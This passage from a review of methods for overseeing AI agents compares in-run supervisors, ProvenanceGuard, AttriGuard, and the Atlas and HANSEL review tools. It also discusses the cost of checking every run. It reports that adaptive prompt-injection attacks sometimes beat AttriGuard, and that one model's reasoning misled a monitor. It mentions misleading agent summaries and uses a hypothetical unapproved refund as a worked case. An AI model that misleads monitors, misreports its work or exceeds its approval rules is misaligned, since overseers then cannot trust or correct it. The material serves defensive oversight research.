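Canale and Soulis tested whether an overseer that explains failures well is also good at preventing them. They had five models supervise runs step by step, using 87 runs made up of the 62 failures and 25 successes. The supervisor didn't know how a run would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the action go ahead or replace it, but it could intervene only once per run. Each intervention carried a 5-point penalty.

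Gemini 3.8 Flash and the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest, with 29.1 and 27.5 points. GPT-6.1 Sol scored lowest, with 18.1, although it had been among the better models at diagnosing completed runs. On the same 62 failures, and without the deduction for intervening, it scored 45.2 points after the runs and 30.6 during them. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference between the two roles.

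GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read something. It required reading in 81 percent of its interventions on failing runs, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other supervisors. The agent could then read the document and still make the same mistake. After a failure, the model can start from the fact that something went wrong and correct the mistake itself, but during the run it has to judge whether there is a problem and when an intervention would still help.

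False alarms are a bigger concern than these scores suggest, because 71 percent of the test runs were heading for failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened in 2 of the 25 successful runs, or 8 percent. At that rate, if only 1 run in 100 were heading for failure, it would interrupt about 79 good runs in every 1,000 and catch at most 10 bad ones. The interruptions did little damage in this test because the agents usually completed their tasks anyway, but they would be more disruptive if each one required a person's attention.

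### Requiring support for each action

Another approach blocks an action unless the record justifies it. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, present ProvenanceGuard, which uses a language model to make three checks before any action that changes something outside the agent:

- The tool must suit the subtask the agent is working on. An agent told to request $30 from Daniel shouldn't call a tool that sends him money.
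- Each value that should come from the record must have a source there. A payment of $300 fails if the user said $30.
- The context must leave only one reasonable action. If the user says "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay, decline or ask, so ProvenanceGuard blocks the payment.

In the third check, the software hides the agent's proposal from the checking model so that the model can't rationalise the agent's choice.

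She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with asking a model directly whether an action was misaligned, by which they mean that it departs from what the user intended. They averaged the results over 11 models:

| | Asking directly | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 14.5% |
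| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 13.0% |
| Cost per run (four commercial models) | $0.003 | $0.011 |

The improvement is largest on Agent-SafetyBench, where most requests were too vague to act on, the problem the third check targets. Only 34 of those runs were aligned, too few to rule out a real increase in false alarms there. The checks added 2.9 seconds per run with one fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model running on the researchers' own machine.

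ProvenanceGuard and Agent-Sentry both depend partly on the agent's stated reasons. ProvenanceGuard uses the agent's own account of its current subtask, and Agent-Sentry asks agents to declare where each argument came from. In ProvenanceGuard's tests, GPT-5 had to reconstruct the subtask account from a log that included the action under review, which probably made the first check easier to pass. She et al. acknowledge that if the agent's plan departs from the user's request, an action that fits the plan can still be wrong. They also exclude free text, such as the body of an email, because nobody expects to find its source in the record.

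In the kettle case, the agent's subtask might be "compensate the customer for the delay", which the refund tool suits. The order number and the $80 come from the order record. Only the third check would be likely to flag the refund, because the agent could have just given a delivery date. The approval rule wouldn't help, because it is in the operator's instructions, and the tested version uses only the user's request, the tool descriptions and the history of tool calls. She and her colleagues say the method could be extended to cover the operator's instructions. This shop would need that extension.

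ProvenanceGuard tests whether an agent's action is supported, not what influenced it. This is often enough to prevent harm, because an overseer can block an unjustified payment without knowing what led to it.

### Running the decision again without outside influence

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether outside content influenced an agent's action. It is designed to stop attackers who hide instructions in web pages or emails that the agent reads. When the agent proposes a tool call, the software prepares versions of the outside content that keep the facts but weaken any language that could steer the agent. It then has the agent make the same decision again with these versions, keeping the earlier steps unchanged. If the agent no longer proposes a similar call, AttriGuard treats the original call as caused by the outside content and flags it.

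He et al. chose not to ask the agent for its reasons because an agent under an attacker's influence might invent a justification. The Mythos 5 record supports their caution, since the model's reasoning text misled a monitoring model.

In tests with four models on two benchmarks, AttriGuard stopped every attack written in advance. It used about twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent and lowered performance on legitimate tasks by about 3 percent, a rough indication of the harm from false alarms. CaMeL, which plans the agent's steps before reading any outside text, also stopped every attack, but it lowered performance by about 20 percent and used about five times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

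AttriGuard doesn't guarantee protection. When He and colleagues simulated attackers who knew exactly how it worked and could keep refining their text, the attacks succeeded in 6.6 percent of cases with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5 to 82.0 percent against other defences that had done well on the simpler attacks.

It is unclear whether AttriGuard would stop the kettle refund. AttriGuard weakens all the outside content at once, so it wouldn't matter that the ratings note and the policy page were each nearly enough to produce a refund. The customer never asked for one, so the refund might well disappear in the second run. But "past refunds earned five-star ratings" contains no instruction to weaken. If the software left it in as an ordinary fact, the agent might propose the refund again, and AttriGuard would let it through. AttriGuard's tests don't cover this case, because they used hidden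 attacks and nobody planted the ratings note.

Even when AttriGuard blocks an action, it doesn't identify the text responsible. The shop would know that something in its own records had prompted the refund, but it would still need separate replays to learn whether to delete the note, take down the page or both.

### Helping people follow a long run

An overseer who returns to a long run has a different problem. Everything may be in the log, but nobody has time to read it. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a workspace for people who use agents to do research. The workspace shows the run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out. Users can open a branch to read the recorded reason for a choice, or start from a finding and trace it back to the decisions behind it.

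Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on questions they had supplied, one with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. The runs averaged 84 minutes and produced about 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments. Participants' median rating of how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Median workload was 8.8 on a 20-point scale with Atlas and 12.0 without it, and every participant felt more confident about what to do next when using Atlas.

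The ordinary interface contained the same information about rejected options, but people struggled to find it in the text. Suh and colleagues also let six participants use Atlas for about a week. One believed from the agent's summary that an experiment had succeeded, until the tree showed that the agent had failed to obtain the intended dataset. This is good evidence that a better display can correct a misleading summary, though only from one case.

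The reasons recorded for each branch are still the ones the agent stated, and they may leave things out. The main study also measured only how people felt, as did Winikoff's study of trust in contrastive explanations. Suh and colleagues say their study doesn't establish whether Atlas helps people verify an agent's work more accurately.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) did measure accuracy in *HANSEL*. Their tool helps people check answers that an agent found on the web. A language model reads the log and picks out the pages behind the answer. HANSEL then reopens those pages with the agent's searches and filters in place and highlights the relevant parts. A user can see at once, for example, that the agent searched for flats in the wrong city, and can correct the search there.

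Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They checked four with HANSEL and four with an interface that linked to the sources. Both tools included the full log.

| | Links to sources | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Average time when correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
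| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL clearly saved time and raised confidence, but accuracy rose by only four answers out of 56, which could easily be chance. When the agent was wrong, people using HANSEL still submitted a wrong answer about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were right, and they warn that people may trust the highlighted evidence too much.

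The evidence is a model's judgement about what the agent relied on. Zhang and colleagues compared the pages the model chose with those two people chose after reading the same logs. About 80 percent of the model's choices matched, and it found 86 percent of the pages the people had chosen. That is enough to make checking faster, but nobody reran the agent to test which pages had influenced the answer.

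Explanations may still improve accuracy, because 14 people are too few to detect a modest gain. But the evidence that explanations make people more confident and save them effort is much stronger than the evidence that they improve judgement. A company that uses such a tool should occasionally give reviewers runs with known errors and count how many of the errors they catch.

### What is affordable for every run

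An overseer can answer some questions about every run from the log alone. The shop could search for every refund over $50 that has no approval request before it, at almost no cost, and it would find the kettle refund immediately. It could also trace every amount and order number to its source. Other questions require extra model calls:

| Question | Extra work | Where it is practical |
|---|---|---|
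| Did the agent pay without approval? | A search of the log | Every run |
| Does the record justify this action? | About 3.6 model calls (ProvenanceGuard) | Every risky action |
| Would the agent do this without outside influence? | About double the tokens (AttriGuard) | Every tool call, if the risk justifies it |
| Which text led to this action? | 80 to 800 short replays, as estimated for the kettle refund | Runs under investigation |
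| What in training made the model act this way? | New training runs | Rare, serious cases, by the developer |

If the shop's agent proposed 10,000 refunds each day, ProvenanceGuard would cost about $110 a day at its average price. Explaining each refund with the smallest set of replays would take 800,000 continuations a day. For ReplayRCA, which dealt with longer runs, Canale and Soulis used 66,074 model calls in total, including development, and more than half of those calls were for continuing runs.

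The shop therefore has to choose which runs to investigate. Naagarajan and Streif tested a method that ranks runs by comparing the model's activations at each step with those from successful runs. The method needs no extra model calls, but the operator must be able to read the activations, which rules out most models that another company hosts. Given one failed run and one successful run, it ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for transcript length alone. A language model that read the transcripts called 99 percent of them failures, so its verdicts barely distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

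The figure for the activation method fell to 62 percent for failures where no tool had returned an error. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the method to decide which runs people should review first, because most of its alarms would be false where failures are rare. It might also miss the kettle refund, where the agent answered the customer and nothing visibly failed.

Within a chosen run, a method that needs little compute can suggest which events to replay. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a small predictor on the results of earlier replays. It picks five events per run, based on features such as an event's position in the graph. On kinds of runs that weren't in its training data, it found 93 percent of the events that replay would have ranked as most influential, while a simpler formula found 73 percent. But the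 replays used for training removed one event at a time, so the predictor would probably miss redundant causes such as the policy page.

Investigating only suspicious runs also misses causes that produce normal-looking runs. The shop could look for these by checking a random sample of refunds. If the ratings note caused 1 refund in 50, a sample of 100 would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one such case. For each sampled refund, the shop could replay the full record 20 times, then replay it 20 times without anything from memory or search. This would take 4,000 continuations in total, and the shop would then need more detailed replays only for the cases where the agent gave the refund less often without that material.
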